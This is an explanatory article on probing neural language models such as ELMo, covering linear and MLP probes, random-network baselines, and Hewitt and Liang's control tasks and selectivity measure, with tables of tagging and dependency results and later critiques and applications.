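# Probe expressivity, control tasks and selectivity: does a probe reveal what a network encodes or learn the task itself?

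## What a probe is and why its accuracy is ambiguous

A neural network that processes language converts each word into a list of about a thousand numbers, called the word's *representation*, and does all its further computation on these lists. Training sets the numbers, and no engineer decides what any of them means. To find out whether they contain recognisable information, such as the word's grammatical category, researchers often train a second, much smaller model, called a *probe*, to predict the category from the numbers alone. When the probe predicts accurately on text it was not trained on, researchers have usually concluded that the network encodes the category.

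A probe's accuracy is ambiguous because the probe also learns. Its training data contain thousands of correct answers, so a capable probe may learn to compute the category from other information in the network's representations. Researchers have disagreed since about 2018 over how to tell whether the network encodes the category or the probe has learned to compute it, and some deny that there is a distinction.

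### Tagging words from ELMo's vectors

Much of the dispute centred on one task and one network, ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models). *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which combines two language models. One predicts each word from the words before it, and the other from the words after it. Both are LSTMs, a type of network that processes a sentence word by word and keeps a running state. For every word, ELMo produces one vector that depends only on the word's spelling and one from each of two LSTM layers. The LSTM vectors depend on the whole sentence, and each consists of 1,024 numbers, half from the forward model and half from the backward one.

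The task is part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling every word in a text as a singular noun, an adjective, a past-tense verb and so on. Researchers usually test on the Wall Street Journal portion of the Penn Treebank, a grammatically annotated corpus with 45 tags. In this literature, tagging is the *target task*, the real property the researcher is probing for.

Tagging needs context because a word can change category. A *word type* is a distinct entry in the vocabulary, and a *word token* is one occurrence of it in a text. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use the sentences "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". Here *blind* is one type with two tokens, an adjective in the first sentence and a verb in the second. A method that uses only word types must give both tokens the same tag, so it gets at least one wrong.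 Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that a table of each word type's most frequent tag still gets 89.9% of English tokens right, so only the last ten points of a tagging score are informative.

To probe ELMo, a researcher first freezes it, so that nothing in the later training can alter its weights, and runs the annotated sentences through it to collect a vector h for each token. The simplest common probe is linear:

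predicted tag probabilities = softmax(Ah + b)

Here A is a matrix with 45 rows, one per tag, and b is a list of 45 offsets. Each row of A gives its tag a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. The softmax function exponentiates the 45 scores and divides each by their total, so that they become probabilities. Training adjusts A and b, 46,125 numbers in all, to raise the probability of the correct tags. The main alternative is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, with one hidden layer:

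predicted tag probabilities = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

W₁ and W₂ are matrices (the formula leaves out the offsets), and g is the ReLU function, which replaces every negative number with zero. With 1,000 hidden units, a common choice, this probe has more than a million weights.

A *probe family* is the set of functions that one of these formulas can produce as its weights vary, and its *expressivity* is the range of input–output relationships it can represent. An MLP can represent some relationships that a linear probe cannot, such as a property that holds exactly when one of two coordinates of h is 1 and the other is 0. A linear probe would need a score w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b that is positive at (1,0) and (0,1) and negative at (0,0) and (1,1). No choice of weights works, because the two scores that should be positive and the two that should be negative have the same sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. An MLP needs only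 two hidden units, since ReLU(h₁ − h₂) + ReLU(h₂ − h₁) equals 1 at (1,0) and (0,1) and 0 at the other two points.

Peters and colleagues trained a linear probe on each LSTM layer of ELMo. The first layer's probe tagged 97.3% of test tokens correctly and the second layer's tagged 96.8%, while three purpose-built taggers in their comparison scored between 97.3% and 97.8%. The researchers argued that a linear classifier adds so little capacity that the result is a direct test of ELMo's representations.

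Much depends on that argument, because the score alone supports less than it appears to. In the blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt (2019) distinguishes the hypothesis people care about from the one a probe can test. People want to know whether the network, without ever seeing a tag, developed some notion of part of speech and relies on it to predict words. A probe can test whether the vectors have features that predict the tag, are accessible to a specific family of functions after specific training on a specific dataset, generalise to held-out examples, and do better than those of a baseline representation. Only the second hypothesis includes the probe family and its training data.

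### The lossless-encoding problem

The ambiguity is clearest in an extreme case described by Hewitt and Liang (2019) in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. If a representation is lossless, meaning that the whole input can be recovered from it, a sufficiently expressive probe could learn any task from it, given enough labelled examples.

1. The input fixes the answer. Leaving aside truly ambiguous sentences and annotators' mistakes, a sentence and a position in it have one correct tag. Call the function that returns it f.
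2. The network turns each input x into a vector h = φ(x). If φ never sends two different inputs to the same vector, then it has an inverse, and h is enough to recover x.
3. Recovering x and then applying f gives a function of the vector alone, f(φ⁻¹(h)), which returns the correct tag every time.
4. If the probe family contains this function, or something close to it, and the training data are enough to find it, the probe will be almost perfectly accurate.

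None of these steps involves grammar. They only require the network to represent different inputs differently, so any other network that does this would produce the same score, whether or not it has been trained. The steps would work equally well if the task were to tell whether a sentence has an odd number of letters. High accuracy is therefore certain in advance and is not evidence of what the network has learned. Hewitt compares the probed network to a camera, which nobody thinks has learned to classify images just because someone can train a network to label its photographs.

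Suppose we replace ELMo's representation of each token with the text of its sentence, enciphered with a fixed key, together with the token's position. Each input has a unique code, and the cipher was built without any information about grammar. A probe large enough to learn to decipher the text and then tag it would match the best part-of-speech taggers, and the usual inference from probe accuracy would be that the cipher encodes parts of speech. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) makes a similar comparison between a photograph of a lion and the raw hexadecimal dump of an image file. The dump contains no less information, but only the photograph would help someone decide whether to run.

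Does any of this apply to real networks and real probes? It depends on the three premises, and they are in different shape.

The premise that different inputs get different vectors is probably true. For ELMo it is a mild assumption. Pimentel and colleagues, who base a formal claim about information on it, point out that sentences are countable while vectors fill a continuous space, so two sentences are very unlikely to get exactly the same vector. For the transformers that have since replaced LSTMs in language modelling, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. In a standard decoder-only transformer with randomly drawn starting weights, two different prompts almost surely never give the same vector at the last position, and gradient-descent training does not change this. They also compared 100,000 prompts with one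 another in six models, about five billion pairs, and found no two with the same vector. Their algorithm recovered the exact text of all 100 prompts they tried from the hidden states of the small model GPT-2. The theorem also covers untrained networks, so distinct vectors are not evidence of learning. It does not establish how far apart the vectors are. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B the closest pair was 0.001 apart, and a probe that had to rely on differences that small would need to be very expressive or trained on a lot of data.

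Actual experiments fall short of the extreme case in both expressivity and data. A typical probe has at most one or two hidden layers and is trained on about 40,000 sentences. If every sentence were assigned a random vector from a codebook, the function in step 3 would still exist, but no probe could learn it from a sample, because the vectors of the training sentences would not help predict those of new ones. The argument strictly concerns a limit, so its practical relevance depends on how close a given probe gets to that limit.

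A probe can mislead without being able to decode whole sentences, as long as it can memorise a list of words. Hewitt imagines a language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a network whose representations contain a symbol, M or N, that matches them only roughly and doesn't distinguish R from S. Real vectors also contain much other information, very likely including the word's identity. A probe that can read the word's identity can memorise which word types are R and which are S, so it can score well even though the network never made that distinction.

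The view that a probe's accuracy is uninformative without a baseline has since become standard. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether benchmark questions have leaked into a model's training data, restates it in its background section.

### Early arguments for linear and for MLP probes

Alain and Bengio had given an earlier reason for keeping probes linear, based on their work with image classifiers. No layer of a network can contain more information about the input than the layer before it, according to a theorem of information theory known as the data processing inequality. Yet linear probes do better at deeper layers. On the image classifier ResNet-50, the probe's error fell almost without interruption from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Since the later layers cannot hold more information about the image's class, they must hold it in a more convenient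 form. Alain and Bengio wanted to measure this convenience, and they compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

Linear probes suit a neural classifier because the classifier's last step is itself a linear map followed by a softmax. Training pushes the network to arrange the classes so that this map can separate them, and a linear probe on an earlier layer measures how linearly separable the classes already are. Most other layers begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs, so a linear probe can find roughly what a later layer could easily read. Training a linear probe is also a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. But Alain and Bengio warned that with enough features, even a linear probe might fit random labels, which would make its measurements "entirely meaningless".

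The argument is somewhat weaker for grammar than for images. An image classifier's final layer predicts the same classes as the probe, whereas ELMo's final layer predicts words, and nothing in its training rewards a clean linear separation of nouns from verbs. Saphra and Lopez (2019) made a similar objection. As Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) summarise it in *Pareto Probing*, most networks are not trained to make information linearly separable, and it may be foolish to expect them to do so anyway.

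Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) gave a similar reason for the opposite choice in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. They wrote ten tasks for probing sentence representations, each with 100,000 training sentences, so that they could train MLPs with many parameters in case the relevant properties were encoded non-linearly. A linear probe would miss such a property, and the researcher would wrongly report that it was absent.

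In their appendix, Conneau and colleagues repeat the experiments with logistic regression, which is a linear probe, and the results differ only modestly from the MLP's. For one of their better networks, trained to translate English into French, the MLP gained more than three percentage points on only three of the ten tasks. These were judging the depth of a sentence's parse tree (45.7% to 51.7%), spotting a noun or verb that does not belong (69.9% to 73.2%), and detecting that two clauses have been swapped (71.8% to 75.4%). Conneau and colleagues observe that these tasks arguably require the most nuanced linguistic knowledge. The MLP may gain more on them because the vectors encode subtle properties non-linearly, or because an MLP learns more of the task itself when the task is hard. The accuracies fit both explanations equally well.

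### Untrained networks as a baseline

Both papers also found that probes can do well on networks with random weights. Alain and Bengio probed a small, untrained digit-recognition network and found that the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across its layers. Conneau and colleagues put random-weight encoders on top of pretrained word vectors. On the task of spotting the word that does not belong, a probe on one of these encoders scored 73.3%, compared with 73.2% for the same architecture trained on English–French translation. They attributed this to helpful biases in the architecture. A linear probe scored 73.0% on the same untrained encoder, so restricting the probe does not remove the effect.

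Such comparisons use the *random-representation baseline*, which is the score of the same probe on an untrained or randomly initialised network. Zhang and Bowman made instructive early use of it, though they mainly wanted to know which training objective teaches a network the most syntax. They trained LSTMs on language modelling, translation, reconstructing the input, and predicting the neighbouring sentence, and left another untrained with random weights. They froze all the networks and trained an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units to tag the Penn Treebank from single hidden states. Then they repeated this with a tenth and a hundredth of the probe's training sentences. The table gives the tagging accuracy, in per cent, of each network's best layer. At all three training sizes, the best of the trained networks was a bidirectional language model, the same general design as ELMo.

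| Probe's training data | Most frequent tag of each word type | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 79.5 | 94.8 |

With all the data, an untrained network scored within 3.2 points of the best network. With about 400 sentences, the gap was 15.3 points, and the untrained network did worse than the word table. Its best score with that little data, 79.5%, came from the random word vectors at the bottom of the network, while the better of its two LSTM layers reached 74.5%. The gap also grew, from 7.7 points to 21.9, on supertagging, a task with 1,327 finer categories that describe how each word combines with its neighbours.

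Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising. Although an untrained LSTM mixes the words of a sentence at random, each hidden state still contains some information about nearby words. A probe trained on many examples could learn to recognise those words and memorise which tag goes with which combination. With few examples, most combinations in the test text would be new to it. To check, they trained probes to identify the word a fixed number of positions away, choosing from about a thousand words of medium frequency. Probes on the untrained networks were more accurate than probes on any trained network.

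This is good evidence that the trained networks' lead in tagging comes from something other than recovering the neighbouring words. The untrained networks were better at recovering those words, so if tagging required nothing else, they should have been better at tagging too, but they were worse. The experiment is weaker evidence about the rest of the trained networks' score. A probe on a trained network may still get a large share of its correct answers by memorising words, and the experiment does not measure how large that share is.

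In a similar comparison, Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo against a random baseline that kept its trained, context-free word vectors but put an untrained bidirectional LSTM on top. A linear probe reached 96.3% on the baseline, 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. With an MLP probe, the figures were 97.1%, 97.3% and 97.0%. Switching to the MLP reduced the first layer's advantage over the baseline from 0.9 points to 0.2 and put the second layer 0.1 points below it. Going by the MLP results alone, one would conclude that ELMo's second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

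Researchers still regularly use this baseline. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) uses a language model with random weights as the practical floor for its probes. In nuclear physics, *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) reports that probes on untrained encoders of particle-detector data clearly beat a naive classifier.

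As Hewitt explains, this baseline compares a probe's score with what the same probe could have achieved before the network learned to use context, but it does not directly show how much the probe can do by itself. A small gap may mean that training added little, or that the probe was strong enough to make up for what the untrained network lacked. Distinguishing these explanations requires a test that keeps the network fixed and changes the labels. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks for this purpose.

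## Control tasks and selectivity

A control task keeps the sentences and the label set of a target task but assigns the labels at random, in a pattern regular enough for a probe to learn. The network cannot have learned the pattern, because it doesn't exist until the researcher draws it with a random number generator. Any accuracy above chance must therefore come from what the probe learns in its own training. Hewitt and Liang require two properties:

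- *Structure*: a token's label depends only on its word type, so every occurrence of a word has the same label, whatever the context.
- *Randomness*: the researcher draws each type's label independently of every other type's.

Let V be the vocabulary and Y the target task's set of labels. For each type v in V, the researcher draws one label C(v) from Y. The control labels of a sentence x₁, …, x_T are then C(x₁), …, C(x_T). For tagging, where Y contains the 45 tags, Hewitt and Liang drew tags in proportion to their frequency in the corpus, so that each would be about as common among the control labels as among the real ones.

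A control task needs structure, which means that a word gets the same label every time it appears. If the researcher drew a new label for every token, a probe could memorise its training data but would do no better than chance on new text. Hewitt and Liang contrast their design with earlier experiments that used such labels to test how far a network can overfit. The label for each word is also chosen at random, so no general rule about language helps and the probe has to memorise each word's label separately.

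### A control task for five words

The sentences "love is blind" and "greed can blind love" use exactly five word types. Suppose the random draws give *love* the label verb, *greed* the label adjective, and *is*, *blind* and *can* the label noun. The seven tokens then have these labels:

| | love | is | blind | greed | can | blind | love |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | noun | verb | adjective | noun | modal | verb | noun |
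| Control label | verb | noun | noun | adjective | noun | noun | verb |

A lookup table with five entries can get all seven control labels right but at most six of the real tags, because *blind* changes from adjective to verb. But the real task is easier if the network represents nouns alike, because *love* and *greed* share a real tag and a probe that has learned the tag of one noun can apply it to others. In the control task, the label of *greed* does not help the probe predict the label of *love*.

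To label a token correctly in the control task, a probe has to recover the word type from the vector and then produce the label it has memorised for that type. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the representation and the probe. Differences in control accuracy between probes trained on the same representation reflect the probes' capacity to memorise, while differences between representations tested with the same probe reflect how easily that probe can read word identity from each one. Hewitt and Liang made both comparisons.

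The method is easy to apply to other corpora. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) maps each word in a part-of-speech dataset to a random tag and uses the same mapping to relabel the training, validation and test sets.

### The ceiling on control accuracy

A probe can't have memorised the label of a word it never met in training. If a share s of the test tokens belong to types that occurred in the training data, and guessing is right with probability c on the others, the best possible control accuracy is

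ceiling = s + (1 − s)c

Suppose a probe is trained only on "love is blind" and tested on "greed can blind love". Two of the four test tokens, *blind* and *love*, belong to word types seen in training. If the probe has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other two correctly, its highest expected accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 62.5%.

The ceiling is much higher on the Penn Treebank. *Mapping Unseen Words to Task-Trained Embedding Spaces* (2015) reports that about 2–3% of words in the standard development and test sets are unseen. *TnT*, which used its own split of the corpus, found that 2.9% of test tokens were unknown. If a probe guessed one in seven of those correctly, the ceiling would be about 97.5%.

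The target task has no such ceiling, since context and spelling often reveal the category of a new word. The TnT tagger tagged 85.5% of unknown words correctly. A corpus with many unseen words therefore lowers the possible score on the control task more than on the target task, and anyone comparing results between corpora has to allow for this.

### The dependency version

Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for predicting grammatical dependencies. A dependency parse links each word to its *head*, the word it depends on. In "greed can blind love", *blind* is the head of the other three words and, as the root of the sentence, has no head within it. The target task is to predict the position of each word's head. Hewitt and Liang exclude the root from the evaluation and score each prediction separately, so the predicted links don't have to form a tree.

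Here, Hewitt and Liang assign each word type one of three behaviours with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. The possible answers are the positions 1 to T, where T is the sentence's length, so a fixed random position for each type would not work. A type assigned to position 9, for example, would have no valid answer in a four-word sentence.

If *greed* and *is* draw "last", *can* draws "self", and *love* draws "first", then in the second sentence *greed* attaches to *love*, *can* to itself, and *love* to *greed*. In "love is blind", *love* attaches to itself because it is the first word, and *is* attaches to *blind*, which happens to be its real head.

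The probes for this task score each candidate head separately. The simplest, a *bilinear* probe, computes the score h_jᵀAh_i + b for word i and candidate head j, where A is a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, and a softmax turns the scores of all T candidates into probabilities. The MLP versions take the two vectors, concatenated, as input. Because the probes score candidates separately, they can recognise the first or last word of a sentence only from information about position in that word's own vector.

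### Selectivity on ELMo's first layer

Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as a difference between two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the target task − accuracy on its control task

The researcher trains two probes of the same design on the same representations, one with the real labels and one with the control labels. A selective probe predicts the real labels well and the control labels badly.

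If a probe design scores 97 on tagging and 93 on the control task, the control score shows that a probe of this design could have memorised a great deal, which makes its high tagging accuracy weaker evidence about the network. But the probe trained on the real labels may have memorised very little, so the four-point difference does not measure how much the network contributed to the tagging score. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, whereas Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on their materials.

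Their main experiment used the first LSTM layer of ELMo and the standard split of the Penn Treebank, with 39,832 training sentences. They measured accuracy on the development set. MLP-1 has one hidden layer and MLP-2 has two, each with 1,000 units by default. The table gives percentages for probes with the default settings, with dropout (a common form of regularisation) added, and with settings Hewitt and Liang chose by hand to combine high accuracy with high selectivity. Each cell lists target accuracy, control accuracy and selectivity.

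| Task and probe | Default settings | Dropout of 0.4 | Chosen for selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 67.3 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 64.0 / 33.0 |
| Tagging, MLP-1 | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 93.4 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 80.6 / 16.6 |
| Tagging, MLP-2 | 97.3 / 93.2 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 94.1 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 81.7 / 15.4 |
| Dependencies, bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 73.7 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 83.1 / 7.9 |
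| Dependencies, MLP-1 | 92.3 / 93.0 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 93.1 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 84.3 / 6.2 |
| Dependencies, MLP-2 | 93.9 / 92.0 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 93.5 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 89.8 / 3.0 |

Replacing the default linear probe with MLP-1 raises tagging accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 21.6 points. MLP-1 comes within about five points of the ceiling on the control task, so it can memorise the random label of nearly every training word that occurs often enough to affect its accuracy. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the small gain in tagging may reflect the probe's expressivity rather than anything new about ELMo.

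The linear probe scores 71.2% on arbitrary labels, which is a lot of memorising for a model that consists of one weighted sum per tag. This is probably partly because the score counts tokens, and a small number of very common words make up much of any text. The probe still scores 26 points higher on real tags than on arbitrary ones.

The dependency results are less favourable to simple probes. The bilinear probe's default selectivity is only 6.6. The paper's text gives 16.7, but its table lists that figure for the version with dropout. MLP-1 has negative selectivity, meaning it learned the random attachment rules slightly better than English syntax. The control task may be somewhat easy here, since the probe has to memorise one of three behaviours per word instead of one of 45 tags.

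The MLPs are also more accurate than the bilinear probe on this task, by 3.3 points for MLP-1 and 4.9 for MLP-2. Hewitt and Liang infer that some of ELMo's information about syntactic trees is not available to a bilinear function, and accept that a researcher might choose an MLP for that reason. Results from the probes chosen for selectivity only partly support this inference. MLP-1 falls to 90.5%, just below the bilinear probe's 91.0%, while MLP-2 keeps a lead of 1.8 points. But MLP-2 also does 6.7 points better than the bilinear probe on the control task, so its lead may come from a greater capacity to memorise.

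### Restricting the probe

Hewitt and Liang tested five restrictions on both tasks to see whether an MLP probe could keep its flexibility without memorising. The results depended on the task.

| Restriction | Settings tried | Tagging | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller rank or hidden layer | 2 to 45 for tagging, 5 to 100 for dependencies | Worked, with 10 hidden units | Worked, with 50 hidden units |
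| Fewer training sentences | 4,000 and 400 | Worked | Cost too much accuracy |
| Weight decay | 0.01 to 10 | Worked at the right setting | Worked especially well at the right setting |
| Dropout | 0.2 to 0.8 | No consistent benefit for MLPs | Large benefit for the bilinear probe, inconsistent for MLPs |
| Early stopping | 50,000 down to 1,500 training steps | Little effect | Improved the MLPs |

The first restriction limits how much information can pass through the probe, which for an MLP means using fewer hidden units. A linear probe's matrix A is instead written as a product LR, where R reduces the vector's 1,024 numbers to ℓ and L turns those into 45 scores. With ℓ = 10, the linear tagger lost only 0.2 points of tagging accuracy, while its control accuracy fell from 71.2% to 64.0%. MLPs with small hidden layers also tagged almost as well as larger ones and memorised much less. Hewitt and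 Liang conclude that the usual probes, with hundreds or a thousand hidden units, are much larger than the task needs.

The number of weights doesn't explain why the MLP-1 chosen for selectivity scored 80.6% on the control task, well above the linear probe's 71.2%. A full linear probe has 46,125 weights. The paper gives this MLP ten hidden units in one place and 45 in another, which would mean 10,745 or 48,195 weights, so it has either far fewer weights than the linear probe or about as many. The MLP's non-linear step lets it memorise more with a similar number of weights or fewer.

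Reducing the training data improved selectivity for tagging because the probe needs fewer examples to learn real tags than random ones. A real tag applies to thousands of words that may have similar vectors, whereas a random label has to be learned separately for each word. Dependencies are harder to learn, and probes trained on fewer sentences lost too much accuracy on the real task as well. Zhang and Bowman had used the same restriction to separate trained from untrained networks.

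Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the probe's training objective. It produced probes that were both accurate and selective, but only in a narrow range of settings, and nothing indicates in advance what that range is. For the dependency task, the best weight decay values were 0.01 for the bilinear probe and 0.1 for MLP-1.

Dropout's failure mattered most in practice because dropout was the most popular way to regularise probes. It sets a random share of a probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step, so that the probe cannot depend too much on any one of them. On tagging, a dropout rate of 0.4 slightly reduced the selectivity of both MLPs. Researchers use regularisation to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but a probe that memorises word types may have almost no gap, because the labels it has memorised are just as correct for the same words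 in the test set. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a probe has avoided memorising.

Dropout did make the simplest probes more selective, raising the linear tagger's selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8 and the bilinear probe's from 6.6 to 16.7. It also made the bilinear probe more accurate. The bilinear probe was more selective with dropout than with Hewitt and Liang's hand-picked settings (16.7 against 7.9), although they write that those settings were considerably more selective than dropout in all cases. Their results better support their broader recommendation of linear and bilinear probes, which were the most selective of those they tested and were more selective than MLPs even without any search for good settings.

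### Comparing layers

Probes on ELMo's first layer are slightly better at part-of-speech tagging than probes on its second, and researchers had usually taken this to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may instead make it easier for a probe to identify the word, because that layer is closer to the input. The probe can then use what it has memorised about that word, whose identity is a strong clue to its part of speech.

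To examine this, they ran the same probes with default settings on both layers and on the untrained LSTM, their random-representation baseline. The table cells list the same three figures as before.

| Task and probe | Untrained LSTM | ELMo layer 1 | ELMo layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 96.3 / 75.7 / 20.6 | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 96.6 / 65.2 / 31.4 |
| Tagging, MLP-1 | 97.1 / 95.5 / 1.6 | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 97.0 / 88.2 / 8.8 |
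| Dependencies, bilinear | 79.9 / 84.2 / −4.3 | 89.7 / 83.0 / 6.7 | 84.5 / 78.3 / 6.2 |
| Dependencies, MLP-1 | 86.5 / 95.5 / −9.0 | 92.5 / 93.5 / −1.0 | 89.5 / 88.1 / 1.4 |

The linear probe is 0.6 points less accurate at tagging on the second layer than on the first, but 5.4 points more selective. The bilinear probe's selectivity falls from 6.7 on the first layer to 6.2 on the second, so Hewitt and Liang are not quite right to describe the second layer as more selective for every probe. Control accuracy changes more consistently. In all four rows it falls from the untrained network to the first layer and again to the second, which means that word identity becomes harder for these probes to read.

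The comparison with the untrained network is the more persuasive part of the argument. MLP-1 tags no more accurately from ELMo's second layer than from the untrained LSTM. But it has much better access to word identity in the untrained network, where it gets 95.5% of the control labels right, compared with 88.2% on the second layer. Something else in the second layer must make up for the probe's poorer access to word identity, and Hewitt and Liang attribute this to properties that emerged in ELMo's training. These accuracies do not measure how much those properties contribute, since a probe that gets 88.2% of arbitrary labels right can still identify most words.

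The evidence about the two trained layers is weaker. It fits the hypothesis that the first layer leads because it gives better access to word identity, but it would also fit if that layer also represented parts of speech better. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt says the result "merely reopens the question".

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) returned to that question with a different method in *Conditional probing*. They gave one probe both ELMo's context-free vector for the word and the vector from the layer under study, then subtracted the score of a second probe that had only the context-free vector. A layer then gets no advantage from making word identity easy to read, because the context-free vector already provides it. They measured the scores in bits, as the reduction in a linear probe's uncertainty about the tag.

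The ordinary method, which subtracts the baseline's score from the layer's, gave the first layer 0.20 bits on coarse part-of-speech tags and the second 0.16. The new method gave them 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer's lead therefore shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02, and on finer tags from 0.04 to 0.01. These figures are rounded, but they suggest that word identity accounted for roughly half or more of the lead and that the first layer is still slightly better. The new method made a larger difference on the transformer RoBERTa. Under the ordinary method, part-of-speech information had seemed to decay in the later layers, but only the part already available from the context-free vectors did.

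### Control tasks on newer models

The contrast between linear probes and MLPs also appears in much larger networks. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 transformers, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. Their probes predicted a word's inflection (past tense for *walked*) and its lexeme, or base form (*walk*). The control tasks assigned each word form a random class. On average, linear probes were more selective than MLPs with 64 hidden units, even for lexemes, which the MLPs predicted more accurately.

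Selectivity for inflection was between 40 and 60 points. For lexemes it was close to zero at every depth, although linear probes on the early layers of the English models identified 80–100% of lexemes correctly. Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations account for most of this accuracy. However, identifying lexemes is itself close to memorising a list of words, because a word form nearly always determines its lexeme and only a few forms share one. The control task also consists of memorising words, so it is about equally difficult, and selectivity would probably be low whatever the network had learned. Inflection is different because thousands of words share the past tense, and a probe can learn what they have in common.

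Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used selectivity to track what two Pythia language models learn during training. They trained linear probes for 12 properties at 19 points from the first training step to the last. Selectivity was negative throughout for two properties, the length of a word's dependency link and its depth in the parse tree. Wang and colleagues explain that both properties depend more on syntactic context than on the word itself, while word identity is easy to read from the vectors, so the probes learned the random labels more easily than the real ones. Selectivity for both properties still rose steadily, which shows that a network can be learning a property even when selectivity is negative.

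Their experiments also include an extreme case of the ceiling. Five of the properties were statistics of words and short word sequences, such as word frequency, and for these the researchers split the data so that no word or sequence appeared in both the training and test sets. A probe can still learn patterns in the real statistics that apply to new items, but random values have no such patterns, so the control task no longer measured memorisation. The control probes scored below zero, which is worse than always guessing the average, and subtracting these negative scores made selectivity higher than the target score.

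Researchers have also used control tasks for things other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state will succeed, where the states come from a language model writing out its reasoning. Transplants from early positions succeed more often than transplants from late ones, so a probe could score well merely by recognising the position. The researchers therefore assigned each position a random label shared by all its states, just as Hewitt and Liang had assigned each word type a random label shared by all its tokens.

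A second control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. This preserves the success rate at every position, so a probe can still use position to predict the labels but has nothing else to learn. All 50 main probes outperformed this control. The average margin in AUROC (the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen successful state above an unsuccessful one) was 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B.

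## What selectivity leaves out and how controls should be built

Pimentel and colleagues agree with Hewitt and Liang that probing needs a baseline, but they think control tasks are the wrong one. They argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, so a probe's ability to memorise is no reason to distrust it. Some of their objections have good answers. Later experiments found a separate problem with control scores, which depend on the network and the test set as well as on the probe. Some recent controls don't measure the probe.

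### A task with no ambiguity

Pimentel and colleagues first object to the rule that every token of a word type gets the same control label. *Love* is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere. They argue that this rule, combined with random labels, makes the task fairly trivial and unlike natural language.

They show how trivial it is by describing a probe with no learned parameters. It looks up a word in the training data and returns the label the word had there, and for a new word it returns the most frequent label. If a share u of the test tokens are new words, and the most frequent label is wrong for a share e of tokens, then

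accuracy = 1 − u × e

This restates the ceiling on control accuracy, with u = 1 − s and e = 1 − c, so no probe can be expected to exceed it.

The best reply is that the task is supposed to be trivial, because it is meant to measure how well a probe memorises, and a task that also required other skills would measure this less cleanly. The lookup table also has the advantage of receiving the word itself, while a probe has to identify the word from 1,024 numbers. This difference helps to explain why a linear probe reaches only 71.2% on ELMo's first layer when the ceiling is about 97.5%. Although the table has no fitted weights, it stores a label for every word in the training data, so its success does not mean that control tasks are easy for every probe.

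Removing ambiguity has a more serious drawback, because an expressive probe can learn more than a label for each word. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, a probe on an untrained LSTM beat the table of most frequent tags by about four points, presumably by recognising neighbouring words. A probe that learns that the word after *the* is rarely a verb has learned part of the tagging task by itself. Control labels don't depend on neighbouring words, so the control score doesn't measure this ability, and a low score is evidence only against the memorisation of individual words.

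### Memorising as part of knowing a language

Pimentel and colleagues also ask why memorisation should count against a probe. Knowing a language requires memorising much of it, most obviously its words, and researchers who choose probes for their selectivity choose ones that are bad at memorising.

This objection confuses the network's memory with the probe's. If the network learned in training that *greed* is a noun, its vector for *greed* probably has something in common with its vectors for other nouns, and a probe with little capacity to memorise can still find it. Selectivity is meant to expose the probe's own memory, the word list it compiles from labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang also wanted probes to be accurate, so they never proposed maximising selectivity alone.

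The reply works less well for properties that words do not share, such as the lexemes that Li and Subramani probed. For these properties, the real task is close to memorising a list of words, so low selectivity is weak evidence that the network has not learned the property.

### The dispute over plural proper nouns

The two groups also disagree about a specific set of errors. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLP-1 probes to tag words from ELMo's vectors, then inspected their mistakes by hand. The MLPs improved most over the linear probes in telling adjectives from nouns. For example, the corpus tags *rental* in "rental equipment" as an adjective, but the linear probes tagged it as a noun.

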